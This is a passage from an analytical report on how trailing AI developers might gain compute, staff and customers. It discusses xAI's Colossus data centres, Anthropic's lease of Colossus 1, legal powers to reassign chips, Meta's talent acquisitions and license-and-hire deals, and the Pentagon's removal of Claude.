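| Shell | Two to three years for conventional buildings | Reused a factory | Yes, or put up tents |
| Power | About 25 months for grid-connected projects | Ran turbines and batteries first | Only with turbines and tolerant officials |
| Chips | Limited memory and packaging | Bought early, redirected some of Tesla's | Only with money and reserved supply |
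| Networking and commissioning | Thousands of connections to install and test | Began training within weeks of delivery | Probably, with help from suppliers |

### What the speed bought

Colossus 1 was the largest AI data center in the world from September 2024 until June 2025, when New Carlisle overtook it. Epoch AI finds that the record for a single site has doubled about every seven months since Colossus 1 opened. At that rate, a one-year head start is a large advantage, but it disappears unless the company keeps building. xAI did not regain the record until mid-2026.

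xAI used the cluster to train Grok 3, which it released in February 2025, and then Grok 4. On the Artificial Analysis index, which combines results from many tests, Grok 3 trailed the best reasoning models of that spring, which work through a problem at length before answering. Grok 4 took first place in July 2025 with 73 points, three more than OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, but OpenAI's GPT-5 overtook it the following month. In March 2026, Grok 4.20 scored 48 on a newer, harder version of the index, nine points behind the best models from Google and OpenAI.

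xAI thus went from its first model to the top of the index in about 20 months, but held the lead for only a few weeks. SpaceX makes a similar claim about GPQA Diamond, a test of expert-written science questions. It says Grok reached the frontier there within two years of its first release, faster than its main rivals reported. This is impressive, even for a latecomer that could learn from the leaders.

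xAI did not stay ahead partly because it never had the most compute overall. It concentrated its chips in one city, while Google, Microsoft and Amazon spread theirs across many sites. At the end of 2025, xAI had about a third as much compute as OpenAI. A single very large site helps most with one big training run, but developers can divide their experiments among smaller sites.

Compute also cannot replace researchers who know which experiments to run. By March 2026, most of Musk's 11 xAI co-founders had left, and Musk wrote that the company had not been built right the first time and was being rebuilt. It is hard to say how much of Grok's decline the departures caused, since some may have been a response to it.

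xAI also had too few customers to keep its chips in use. Its AI business took in $818 million in the first quarter of 2026, and some of that presumably came from the social network X, which xAI had bought a year earlier. In May it agreed to lease all of Colossus 1 to Anthropic, a competitor that had far too few chips to meet demand for its models.

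## Anthropic's lease of Colossus 1 and the reassignment of existing chips

A developer that can't wait for a new data center can take over chips that are already running. Anthropic rented Colossus 1 from SpaceXAI in May 2026 and expected to have the site's full capacity of more than 300 megawatts and over 220,000 Nvidia chips "within the month", according to Anthropic's *Higher usage limits for Claude and a compute deal with SpaceX*. xAI had taken four months to get its first 100,000 chips running there.

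### The lease

*SpaceX, Adding It Up*, by Cape Fear Advisors, dates the signing of the lease to May 3, three days before the companies announced it. Neither announcement gives the date Claude models first ran at Colossus 1. SpaceX charged a reduced fee in May and June while it handed over capacity, but by then the deal also covered part of Colossus 2.

The move was quick because the buildings, power and network were already working. Anthropic already ran Claude on Nvidia chips, as well as on Amazon's and Google's, so it had less software to adapt than a company new to Nvidia hardware.

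SpaceXAI could spare Colossus 1 partly because of the site's defects. Constantin (2026), in *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic*, cites a Bloomberg report that SpaceX had trouble with delays and mismatched chips when it tried to link Colossus 1 to its other data centers. SpaceXAI's *New Compute Partnership with Anthropic* (2026) lists three types of Nvidia chip at the site. Mixed chips are awkward for a single training run because the faster ones have to wait for the slower ones. The mixture matters much less for serving subscribers, which is Anthropic's stated purpose, because each type of chip can run its own copies of the model. Morningstar's *Anthropic strikes SpaceX deal to fuel Claude Code growth* quotes Musk's explanation, which was simply that SpaceXAI had already moved its training to Colossus 2.

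The deal grew quickly. SpaceX disclosed the original terms in its share-sale filings in May and June, and Anthropic disclosed the amended terms in its own filings in October. The table draws on *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026), which compares the two sets of filings, and on *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (Bloomberg, 2026).

| | SpaceX's filings, May and June | Anthropic's filing, October |
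|---|---|---|
| Monthly payment at full capacity | $1.25 billion | about $3.1 billion, expected from December 2026 |
| Maximum total | nearly $45 billion | $120.5 billion |
| Term | to May 2029 | into 2029 |
| Earliest date to give notice | after three months | January and March 2027, for separate agreements |
| Notice period for either side | 90 days | 90 days |

Musk said that SpaceX, not Anthropic, had asked for the short initial term. SpaceX wanted to be able to take the chips back if its own demand grew, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Mocks Anthropic With Chilling AI Warning*. In June SpaceX told the Securities and Exchange Commission that if Anthropic left, the capacity "would easily be redeployed to other customers". SpaceX had a reason to make this sound easy, because it was then arguing that its business did not depend on the contracts, but the shortage of chips makes the claim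 believable.

An owner that can reclaim its chips has some power over a leading developer. Musk said he reserved the right to take back the compute if Anthropic's AI harmed humanity. Willison (2026), in *Notes on the xAI/Anthropic data center deal*, called this a new supply-chain risk for Anthropic. Under the October terms, SpaceX could instead use the ordinary exit clause, but Anthropic would keep the chips until at least the spring of 2027. SpaceX would also lose a great deal of money, because one customer, whom Bloomberg identified as Anthropic, supplied 34.5 percent of its revenue in the third quarter of 2026.

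The lease's future is unclear. According to an unconfirmed summary of an Anthropic meeting with analysts that circulated online on November 11, the lease would not continue beyond mid-2027 (Infobae's *Anthropic pagará hasta USD 120.500 millones a SpaceX por cómputo* (2026)). A week later Musk said Anthropic would most likely want another 10 gigawatts. IBTimes UK's *SpaceX in Mad Dash to Finish New Data Centres* notes that no contract for this exists, and SpaceX's entire capacity was 1.7 gigawatts at the end of September.

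### How much compute the front-runners use

Followers could in principle take over many more chips. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the five best-supplied developers (OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the AI labs inside Google and Meta) probably used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025.

The estimate starts from total chip sales of about 20 million H100-equivalents. If buyers take three months to install chips, about 16 million were running at the end of the year, and if they take six, about 12 million. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together probably had fewer than 4 million, which is 20 to 30 percent of the installed chips, depending on the delay. Cloud companies also run OpenAI's and Anthropic's models for their own customers, which might add another 5 percentage points. Google and Meta owned about a third of the world's compute, but they also used it to serve cloud customers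 and to choose which posts and advertisements people see. Epoch AI guessed that their frontier labs had about half of that compute, or roughly 15 percent of the world total.

The high ends of these ranges add up to 50 percent, so "less than half" is likely but not certain. Epoch AI's revised figures from September support the same conclusion, giving the five developers 6.1 million H100-equivalents, which is 38 percent of 16 million but 51 percent of 12 million. The cloud company CoreWeave reported cutting its installation time from about three months to a few weeks during 2025, which supports the larger total. But Nvidia may record a sale before the cloud company receives the chips. The division of chips within Google and Meta is also largely guesswork.

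The remaining chips already run open-weight models, smaller developers' products, image and video generators, and recommendation systems. Customers have reserved much of this capacity under long-term contracts, and a good part of it is in China, so a follower could redirect far less than half the world's compute.

### How fast the reserve could shrink

Epoch AI illustrates the trend with two firms that start with 20 percent of world compute. They quadruple their compute every year, as OpenAI did through 2025, while the world total triples. Their share therefore grows by a third each year:

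share after *t* years = 20% × (4 ÷ 3)<sup>*t*</sup>

The table works this through and adds what happens to everyone else.

| Year | Two leaders' share | Everyone else's compute, compared with the leaders' | Everyone else's compute, compared with the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 4 times | 1 |
| 1 | 27% | 2.8 times | 2.8 times |
| 2 | 36% | 1.8 times | 7 times |
| 3 | 47% | 1.1 times | 18 times |
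| 4 | 63% | 0.6 times | 37 times |
| 5 | 84% | 0.2 times | 48 times |

The leaders pass 80 percent just before the end of the fifth year. Epoch AI's estimate for OpenAI and Anthropic at the end of 2025 was 15 to 20 percent. Starting from 15 percent would delay passing 80 percent by about a year.

After five years, followers still have almost 50 times as much compute as they started with, which would help them with jobs of a fixed size, such as checking their own software for flaws. But they would be far worse off than they are now in any contest that depends on matching the leaders' output.

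Dylan Patel, who runs the research firm SemiAnalysis, expects the change to come sooner. In an interview summarized by the newsletter The AI Corner, he said the leading labs' power capacity was tripling each year while the world's was doubling, so two labs would control most usable compute by late 2028. Applied to Epoch AI's starting range, those rates give a share of 51 to 68 percent at the end of 2028. The forecast depends on three more years of unusually fast growth.

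Neither trend can last indefinitely, because two firms cannot use more chips than the world has. Epoch AI expects that the firms will have to grow more slowly or get chipmakers to expand faster as they approach this limit. To keep quadrupling, they would need the industry to more than double its capital spending each year, from a level that might already be $1 trillion in 2027.

### Who gets the spare chips

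At the end of 2025, Anthropic had less compute than OpenAI or Google DeepMind. Leasing Colossus 1 alone enlarged its chip fleet by about a quarter. On an optimistic reading, the lease let a company that was behind in chips catch up somewhat within weeks, without building anything.

But Anthropic was behind only in chips. Its models were among the best, and its annualized revenue had risen from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first three months of 2026. The company that leased it the chips had a weaker model and few customers. In an open market, spare chips go to whoever can earn the most from them, usually a developer near the frontier.

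Patel estimates that Anthropic's revenue is $50 million a year for each megawatt of compute, against a basic cost of $10 million to $15 million. A developer with such margins can pay far more than the usual rent and still make money. Under the original terms, SpaceX could collect $3.75 billion a quarter, more than four times its whole AI business's revenue in the first quarter of 2026. By the third quarter that business had revenue of about $7.56 billion, according to Business Today's *SpaceX’s AI business gets a major boost from Anthropic*, and most of its AI income came from renting out compute.

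The original deal covered about 325,000 chips, so Anthropic agreed to pay around $3,850 a month per chip, or a little over $5 an hour. Epoch AI suspected that this included a large premium. Rental prices across the industry had already risen about 30 percent in 2026, probably because OpenAI and Anthropic were buying so much. Renting 100,000 chips at Anthropic's rate would cost a follower about $4.6 billion a year, more than SpaceX's AI business earned in 2025.

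Google, also a front-runner, was SpaceX's next large customer. It agreed to pay $920 million a month from October 2026 for about 110,000 chips. That is more than twice as much per chip as Anthropic pays, though the types of chip may differ. Khaleej Times' *SpaceX quarterly revenue jumps, beats estimates as AI business surges* (2026) names a third customer, Reflection AI, a much smaller American developer. Followers can therefore rent some capacity, but they are bidding against much richer companies.

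Leading developers are also reserving chips that haven't been made yet. Anthropic's amended filing of November 10 disclosed commitments of about $900.9 billion, almost all for computing and infrastructure, according to IBTimes UK's *'Misanthropic and Evil'*. Some of these depend on other companies' financing or permits. Infobae reports that Anthropic's contracts with Google, Amazon and Microsoft are mostly non-cancelable and require payment even for unused capacity. The SpaceX lease is more flexible but more expensive. Such short-term compute cost Anthropic $5.0 billion in a single quarter, and *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) describes it as a bridge until the company's long-term capacity arrives.

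### What Washington could order

A government could direct chips to a user who would never get them through the market. In the United States, the main legal basis would be Title I of the Defense Production Act of 1950, which covers materials, services and facilities.

The Act lets the president require a company to accept a contract that promotes national defense and to perform it before its other work. Officials call such a contract a rated order. The Pentagon places roughly 300,000 a year, mostly for routine military supplies. The Act also protects a company from damages if it breaks another contract to comply. On its face, then, a rated order for computing at Colossus 1 could take precedence over Anthropic's lease, even during the months when neither party can cancel it.

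The president can also allocate scarce resources. Commerce Department regulations let officials make a company reserve capacity for future rated orders, direct it to do or stop doing something, or limit how much of a resource goes to a particular use. For AI, that could mean reserving a tenth of a data center's capacity or capping the number of chips used for training. To control the general distribution of a material in the civilian market, the president must first find that it is scarce and essential to national defense, and that the government cannot meet defense needs without seriously disrupting normal supply. Allocation is rare, but the Federal Emergency Management Agency used it in April 2020 to keep masks and gloves in the country.

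An order to share existing chips could take effect much faster than an order to manufacture something. In March 2020, President Trump ordered General Motors to accept a federal contract for ventilators. GM and its partner Ventec took about five months to finish delivering 30,000 of them, even though they had begun preparing before the order.

Two administrations have turned to the Defense Production Act in dealing with AI developers, but neither used it to reassign chips. In October 2023 President Biden used the Act's information-gathering powers to make companies report very large training runs and computing clusters. Trump revoked that order in January 2025. In February 2026 Pentagon head Pete Hegseth threatened to invoke the Act against Anthropic in a dispute over the company's limits on military use of Claude. He declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk instead, so the courts never had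 to decide whether the Act allowed him to compel the company.

There is no public record of an order under the Act transferring AI compute from one developer to another. The Act defines national defense broadly enough to include energy, space and the protection of critical infrastructure, but a court might not accept that helping a weaker commercial rival qualifies. The regulations also let a company refuse an order for a service it does not supply. SpaceX could hardly refuse on that ground after renting compute to Anthropic and Google, but a developer that uses all its chips for its own models might be able to.

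The Act does not let the president take ownership of a data center. Congress let the Act's requisition powers lapse in 1953, a year after the Supreme Court blocked President Truman's seizure of the steel mills. Most of the remaining powers expire unless Congress renews them. Washington also might not use these powers to help followers. A president who wanted one American developer to win a race with China could use the same orders to move followers' chips to the leader.

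### What European governments could order

The European Union's powers are weaker. Its Internal Market Emergency and Resilience Act, which has applied since May 2026, lets the European Commission ask companies to prioritize crisis-related orders once member governments have declared an emergency. Companies may decline, but an order they accept takes precedence over their other contracts. The 2023 Chips Act allows binding priority orders in a declared semiconductor crisis, but only for certain chip manufacturers, mainly ones that have received public support or special status. Those orders do not reassign chips already in a data center.

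National governments can go further and requisition resources in an emergency. Since 2023, French law has let the cabinet requisition any goods or services needed to meet a present or foreseeable threat to the nation's essential activities. The wording seems broad enough to cover a data center, but no French court has ruled on such a case. Britain's Civil Contingencies Act of 2004 allows ministers to requisition property in a serious emergency, although their regulations lapse within days unless Parliament approves them. Ministers did not use this power even during the Covid-19 pandemic.

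The Dutch government has come closest to testing such powers on the chip industry. In September 2025 it used a 1952 law on the availability of goods to block important decisions at Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chipmaker based in the Netherlands. China responded by restricting exports from Nexperia's Chinese plant, and European carmakers soon ran short of chips. The Dutch government suspended its order in November. It had legal authority over Nexperia's headquarters, but much of the production it wanted to protect was in China.

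A European government that wanted compute would face a similar problem, since most of the largest fleets of AI chips are in the United States. Colossus 1 alone has about six times the computing power of the systems Mistral was running. If France requisitioned Mistral's chips, it would only be taking them from the country's leading AI developer.

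## Meta's hiring spree and the deals that move AI staff

The Defense Production Act lets Washington decide whose order a data center fills first, but it expressly excludes employment contracts. A developer that has chips but too few good researchers therefore has to persuade people to join it. Meta has tried this on a larger scale than anyone else. At the end of 2025, its chip fleet was nearly as large as Anthropic's, but its models had fallen well behind. Meta had a competitive model about ten months after its first big recruiting deal, and it briefly matched OpenAI on a widely used index almost 15 months after that deal.

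### Llama 4 and the summer of 2025

Meta released the first two models of its Llama 4 family on April 5, 2025. One of them, Maverick, immediately ranked second on LMArena, a site where users choose between anonymous answers from two models. According to *Llama 4 is a technical triumph and a strategic stumble* (2025), researchers then noticed Meta had disclosed that the version on the site differed from the one it had released. The released version later ranked 32nd. Critics also accused Meta of training its models on test questions, a claim a Meta executive called "simply not true" (Fortune, 2026). Meta had announced a much larger third model, Behemoth, but kept postponing it.

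On June 12, 2025, Meta paid $14.3 billion for 49 percent of Scale AI, a company that prepares training data. Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, moved to Meta with a few colleagues. On June 30 Mark Zuckerberg put him in charge of a new division, Meta Superintelligence Labs, and named 11 other recruits, seven of whom had worked at OpenAI.

Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, claimed that Meta had offered his staff signing bonuses of $100 million. Press reports put the package for Ruoming Pang, who had led Apple's work on large models, at more than $200 million over several years, and the one for Matt Deitke, a 24-year-old researcher, at about $250 million over four. Andrew Tulloch, a co-founder of the start-up Thinking Machines Lab, reportedly turned down an offer worth up to $1.5 billion over six years, though Meta disputed that description of the offer. He later joined Meta, in October 2025.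 Such packages consist largely of shares that employees receive over several years, so their value depends on the share price and on how long people stay.

Two of the researchers Meta hired returned to OpenAI within a month of joining. In August Meta split the division into four groups, including TBD Lab, a small unit for its leading models. It also paused most hiring after recruiting more than 50 people. In October it cut about 600 jobs from its AI staff but spared TBD Lab. In November Yann LeCun, who had founded Meta's AI research laboratory in 2013, announced that he was leaving to start a company.

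### From the first hires to parity

The division's first model, Muse Spark, came out on April 8, 2026, just under ten months after the Scale deal. Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026) describes it as a clean break from Llama. It entered the Artificial Analysis index in fourth place, behind models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic (Artificial Analysis' *Muse Spark* (2026)). It did very well on some health and image tests but fell short in coding and agentic work, where a model uses tools for multi-step tasks, according to *Life After Llama*. Meta could deploy it quickly because it already had the users. The company began adding the model to WhatsApp, Instagram and Facebook, where it says its assistant reaches billions of people (Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026)).

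Three updates followed in five months. Artificial Analysis changes its tests often, so scores from different months are not directly comparable. Muse Spark scored 52 in April but only 43 on the version of the index in use that July, according to Artificial Analysis' *Muse Spark 1.1* (2026). The table therefore compares each Meta model with the best rival on the same version.

| Date | Meta's model | Score | Best rival | Gap |
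|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2026 (July's version) | Muse Spark | 43 | at least 51 | at least 8 |
| July 2026 | Muse Spark 1.1 | 51 | 60 | 9 |
| August 2026 | Muse Spark 1.2 | 54 | 61 | 7 |
| September 2, 2026 | Muse Spark 1.3, as sold | 61 | 66 | 5 |
| September 7, 2026 (harder tests) | Muse Spark 1.3, maximum setting | 48 | 53 | 5 |
| October 2026 | Muse Wonder Full | 56 | 58 | 2 |

The August figures come from Artificial Analysis' *Muse Spark 1.2* (2026), and the October figures from Hindustan Times' *Meta believes Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full models have touched the*, which reports on Meta's next family of models.

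In early September, the version of Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 on general sale scored 61, and a day later OpenAI's new GPT-6 Astra got the same score on the same version of the index. Meta appeared to be ahead because Muse Spark 1.3 scored 62 in a setting that reasons at greater length, but Artificial Analysis' *Muse Spark 1.3* (2026) shows that only Meta's partners could use that setting at first. At that point Astra had not improved on OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, according to the Artificial Analysis findings that Willison (2026) quotes.

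By September 7 Artificial Analysis had replaced several tests with harder ones, and Astra led Muse Spark 1.3 by 53 points to 48. Muse Spark 1.3 had beaten every other model on one of the discarded tests, a simulation of customer service at a bank, which accounted for the largest part of its improvement over version 1.2. Even so, its score fell by 14 points, about the same as GPT-5.6 Sol's and Claude Fable 5.1's, while Astra's fell by only eight. Most of the reversal therefore reflects Astra's strength on harder work, which the older tests had not shown.

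The overall score doesn't show other differences between the models. On a separate index of coding agents, Astra scored 62 and Muse Spark 1.3 scored 54, according to Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra ties leadership with Claude Fable 5.1* (2026). Muse Spark cost $0.55 a task on the early September version of the index, compared with $0.95 for GPT-5.6 Sol, which had the same score. Neither index measures how many users a company can serve at once or covers its unreleased models. Wang cautioned that benchmarks don't always reflect real use, according to Mint's *Meta launches Muse Spark 1.3, challenging OpenAI and Anthropic*.

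Meta thus took 14 months and three weeks from the Scale deal to reach rough parity, if parity means matching OpenAI's best model at the time on general tests. It took about 16 months to meet a stricter standard, coming within two points of the best model from any company. In October 2026 Meta said that it had begun its overhaul 14 months earlier, according to Free Press Journal's *Meta Launches Muse Wonder & Muse Wonder Full Advanced AI Models*. That would be August 2025, after most of the famous recruits had signed. The Scale deal is the more useful starting point for a follower planning a similar effort.

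Meta also has to release new models to keep its position. By late November, Muse Spark 1.3 scored 37 on the latest version of the index, below the median of 44 for models at similar prices (Artificial Analysis' *Muse Spark 1.3*).

It is hard to say how much of its recovery Meta owes to its recruits, because the company was also adding chips and trained Muse Wonder at a new gigawatt-scale data center. Other developers have come close without such pay. On the early September version of the index, Z.ai's GLM-5.3 scored 60, one point below the version of Muse Spark that developers could buy. Z.ai has far fewer chips than Meta, and there are no reports of it paying anyone hundreds of millions of dollars. The money probably saved Meta time, since it could hire people who had already built leading models instead of waiting for its own staff to learn.

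### How a license-and-hire deal works

In an acqui-hire, a company buys a start-up for its engineers and drops the product. In a variant that has become common in AI, the buyer licenses the start-up's technology and hires its founders and chosen employees without acquiring the company, as the law firm Mintz (2026) explains. The start-up passes much of the money to its investors and carries on with its remaining staff. Lawyers often call this a reverse acqui-hire, but "license-and-hire" describes it better.

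These deals appeal to buyers partly because they can be faster than mergers. Companies must notify the US authorities of mergers above $133.9 million in 2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *Talent Acquisitions Can Face FTC Scrutiny Under Merger Laws* (2026). They must then normally wait 30 days, and a full investigation can take a year. The requirement applies to purchases of voting shares and assets. A non-exclusive license usually counts as neither, and Meta's shares in Scale carried no votes. Shannon (2026) argues in *Reverse Acqui-Hires and the Quiet Consolidation of Big Tech* that buyers design these deals to escape merger review.

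The buyer can also take the researchers and leave behind the customers, debts and less useful staff. The license fee gives investors a reason to let the team leave, and the contract can settle legal claims in advance. Microsoft paid Inflection, a chatbot developer, $620 million for a license and another $30 million for a promise not to sue over the hiring, according to the American Action Forum.

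| Deal | Price | People who moved | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft and Inflection, March 2024 | $650 million | Founders and 70 employees | First large in-house model after 17 months |
| Google and Character.AI, August 2024 | about $2.7 billion | Both founders and about 30 of 130 staff | A founder became a technical leader of Google's Gemini models within weeks |
| Google and Windsurf, July 2025 | $2.4 billion | Both founders and about 40 of 250 staff | New coding tool after four months |
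| Nvidia and Groq, December 2025 | $20 billion | Chief executive and reportedly about 90% of staff | Groq-based product announced after three months |
| Meta and Virtue AI, 2026 | Not public | Not public | Ended by October 2026 |

Google's deal with Windsurf, which made an AI coding tool, best shows how fast such deals can work. OpenAI had agreed to buy Windsurf for about $3 billion, but its exclusive right to buy the company lapsed in July 2025, and Google announced its own deal the same day. Another start-up, Cognition, bought what remained of Windsurf three days later. The team that moved to Google released a new tool, Antigravity, in November.

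Microsoft needed four times as long to produce a model after hiring Inflection's staff, and the model entered LMArena in 13th place. This was partly because, until October 2025, Microsoft's contract with OpenAI restricted which models it could train. The tasks also differed. The Windsurf team built a product around Gemini, which already worked, while the people who joined Microsoft and Meta had to produce new models.

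The prices are a poor measure of what a researcher is worth, because they also covered licenses and had to satisfy investors. Dividing price by staff gives about $9 million per person for Inflection, $60 million for Windsurf and $90 million for Character.AI. Paying for a team also doesn't ensure that it will fit in. Meta brought in the team of Virtue AI, a security start-up, but parted with the start-up less than a year after the deal. "Unfortunately, the arrangement didn't work out as planned," a spokesperson told Gold (2026), in *Meta parts ways with Virtue AI*.

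These deals often weaken the companies that might have become followers. Inflection, Character.AI and Adept had all trained their own large models before their best people left for much larger companies that already had the money and chips. Adept lost about two-thirds of its staff to Amazon in 2024.

### What the competition authorities did

In September 2024, Britain's Competition and Markets Authority decided that Microsoft's hiring of Inflection's team, together with the license, amounted to a merger it could review. It cleared the deal because Inflection was too weak a competitor for its loss to matter much. The European Commission also regarded the deal as a merger but dropped the case when the member states that had asked it to review the deal withdrew their requests. Germany's competition authority agreed that such deals can be mergers but found that Inflection did too little business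 in Germany for it to intervene.

American officials became more active in 2026. In January Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), said it was starting to examine whether companies use these deals to avoid merger review. Commissioner Mark Meador said the agency could examine them even when nobody had filed a notification. According to WilmerHale's *FTC Eyeing Acquihire Transactions in Tech Industry* (2026), officials are also concerned that a buyer can cripple a young competitor by taking its key people. Three Democratic senators, Warren, Wyden and Blumenthal (2026), urged the FTC and the Justice Department to act, citing the Windsurf and Groq deals.

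By September the Justice Department was investigating whether Nvidia had structured the Groq deal to avoid review, according to The Next Web's *The Justice Department is investigating whether Nvidia structured its Groq deal*. Meanwhile, Nvidia was talking to Rebellions, a Korean maker of similar chips.

None of these inquiries is known to have reversed a license-and-hire deal. An authority can cancel a license or impose a fine, but it can hardly make engineers return to an employer they left two years ago. Investigations after a deal closes therefore do little to slow a buyer in a hurry. A rule requiring companies to notify regulators of such deals in advance would slow them, including deals by followers trying to catch up.

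### How many people could move in a crisis

Meta was hiring in peacetime and from a very small group of people. In 2025 Naveen Rao, then an AI executive at the software company Databricks, guessed that fewer than 1,000 people in the world could build a leading model. The number depends on what counts as building one, and Chinese developers have shown that capable young graduates can learn the work in a few years. But over a few months the supply of experienced people is nearly fixed, so developers have to hire them from each other.

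This makes hiring from the leader especially attractive, because it both helps the follower and slows the leader. But the leader can respond, and OpenAI gave many of its researchers large retention bonuses in August 2025. Recruits can also leave. Luke Metz went from OpenAI to Thinking Machines Lab, back to OpenAI and then, in August 2026, to Meta (Fried 2026, *Meta hires OpenAI veteran Luke Metz*). Two weeks later, news broke that Tulloch was leaving Meta after about 11 months. He had waited to leave until the company launched its Muse models and assistant, according to *AI researcher Andrew Tulloch is leaving Meta* (Albergotti 2026).

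A new employee doesn't bring everything the old team knew. Much of what makes researchers productive is tacit knowledge, skill they cannot fully write down. In the early 1970s the sociologist Harry Collins studied British laboratories that were trying to build a new type of gas laser. He found that none had succeeded using written sources alone, and that success required contact with someone who had already built one. Training a large model involves similar skills, such as recognizing early that a run is going wrong or guessing which result from a small experiment will hold at full scale.

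Teams also divide this knowledge among their members. One person knows how to prepare the data, another knows how to keep tens of thousands of chips working together, and each knows whom to ask about the rest. A license-and-hire deal can move such a team intact, but Meta hired individuals from several companies who had never worked together. They presumably spent some of the ten months before Muse Spark learning to work as a team.

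The people who run data centers are also hard to replace, and in a crisis few companies would have time for the careful handover that Meta planned in 2026. Santosh Janardhan, who built much of Meta's data center network over 17 years, announced in November that he would step down. He planned to stay until the end of March to help his successor, Dave Brown, who had joined Meta earlier in the year after almost two decades at Amazon's cloud business (News India Times' *Meta’s Long-Time Head Of Infrastructure, Engineering Santosh Janardhan To Depart In 2027* (2026)).

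### Contracts, visas and exit bans

Employees can move between two Californian companies with almost no legal delay. Since 1872, California has refused to enforce most non-compete clauses, which forbid people to work for a rival after they leave. Most American employees can also resign without notice. Trade secret law forbids them to take documents or code, but not to use their general skill. Some other states do enforce non-competes. The Federal Trade Commission tried to ban nearly all such clauses in 2024, but a federal court blocked the rule and the agency abandoned its appeal in 2025.

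Hiring from rivals takes longer in Britain. Press reports in 2025 said that Google DeepMind had bound some of its London staff to non-competes of up to a year and paid them while they waited. Notice periods of several months are common for senior staff in Europe. Chinese law allows non-competes of up to two years if the employer pays compensation. The best models can change several times in a year, so after a wait that long, part of what a new hire knows will be out of date.

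Immigration rules matter more when the recruit is abroad. The United States grants private companies 85,000 new H-1B visas for skilled workers each year by lottery, and the winners usually can't start work before October. Since September 2025 it has also charged $100,000 for many applicants outside the country, which Meta can easily afford but which could be a serious expense for a start-up. Leading researchers can get in faster on the O-1 visa for people of extraordinary ability, which has no annual limit. Someone who already holds an H-1B can change employers as soon as the new one files a petition. Most of Meta's famous recruits already worked in the United States, so Meta largely avoided this delay.

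Chinese restrictions would be much harder to get around. In early 2025 the press reported that DeepSeek had taken some employees' passports and that officials were advising prominent AI founders not to visit the United States. Manus, a start-up that makes AI agents, moved its headquarters from China to Singapore in 2025, and Meta agreed that December to buy it for more than $2 billion. China's commerce ministry opened a review in January 2026, and by March two of the founders were reportedly unable to leave China. In April the government prohibited the purchase and told the companies to undo it, despite the company's move to Singapore.

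Such limits help China keep its researchers, and Chinese companies can still hire one another's staff. But the limits cut off followers elsewhere from one of the largest sources of talent. Half of the 44 people on a purported list of Meta's new division that circulated in July 2025 came originally from China. Other governments could impose similar limits in a crisis, arguing that what a researcher knows is as sensitive as a model's weights.

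### AI agents in place of missing staff

A follower can also give some of the work to AI agents, which don't require visas or notice periods. Agents are already useful for the engineering that takes up much of a researcher's day. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a set of 66 difficult computer tasks that includes machine learning, GPT-6 Astra succeeded 59 percent of the time, compared with 40 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Artificial Analysis. On another test, which covers office work across several business applications, GPT-6 Astra completed every part of a task without breaking a rule 42 percent of the time.

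These tests give the agent a clear goal and a way to tell whether it has succeeded. Writing code to run an experiment is similar, so a good agent may well do work that would otherwise have needed another engineer. Deciding which experiment should get a week on 10,000 chips is much less like the tests. That judgment is also the scarcest thing Meta was paying for, and agents cannot learn it from published papers if nobody has written it down.

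A follower can have strong agents of its own. In Meta's own comparison, Muse Wonder Full scored 57.5 on a test of long coding projects, against 46.3 for Claude Opus 5.5 and 42.5 for Astra, though both rivals beat it on Terminal-Bench 4.0. But agents run on chips, so a developer that lacks both people and compute can replace few of its missing people with agents. Renting the leader's agents would ease the chip shortage, but the follower would then depend on its rival for part of its research work.

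## Replacing one AI supplier with another at short notice

A developer with a good model, enough chips and enough staff still needs other organizations to use its model. In 2026 the Pentagon took just over seven months to stop using Anthropic's Claude and move to rival models, although its own orders allowed about six. The coding tool Cursor faced a similar loss that autumn, when OpenAI planned to withdraw its models, but the companies settled before anyone had to switch. Most of the evidence on how long a forced replacement takes therefore comes from the Pentagon's switch.

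### The order to remove Claude

American defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. In March 2026 Anthropic was still the only AI company with models on the Pentagon's classified systems, according to CBS News' *Internal Pentagon memo orders military commanders to remove Anthropic AI technology*. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) records that Anthropic got its top secret clearance only after 18 months of vetting.

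On February 27, after talks over the permitted uses of Claude failed, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately, but gave the Pentagon and similar users six months, a limit that Hegseth repeated. In early March the Pentagon's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, gave commanders 180 days, until about the start of September, to remove Anthropic's products from all their systems, including those for nuclear weapons, missile defense and cyber warfare. Contractors had the same deadline for their Pentagon work. Davies said she would consider exemptions only for critical missions with no workable alternative.

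Civilian agencies acted much faster. The Office of Personnel Management blocked Claude the same day, and the Treasury removed Anthropic's models within a week. But these agencies were only switching Claude off. On March 2, the Department of Health and Human Services was still telling staff to work out what depended on Claude and to look for alternatives.

The Pentagon used two laws to label Anthropic a supply-chain risk, so the company challenged the label in two courts. A federal judge in California ruled for Anthropic on August 27, six months after Trump's order, finding that the government had illegally punished it for criticizing official policy. The federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., which heard the challenge under the other law, refused in April to suspend the label during a war (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*) and upheld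 it in September by two votes to one. The government needed only one win to put contractors that rely on Claude at risk (Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer 2026, *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*). Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on November 18 (Foretek 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*).

The lawsuits did not stop the removal, but the prospect of a settlement gave people a reason to delay. In March some military users were stalling, and others were preparing to return to Claude once the dispute ended, according to Military Times' *Hegseth wants Pentagon to dump Claude* (2026).

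### How far the Pentagon got

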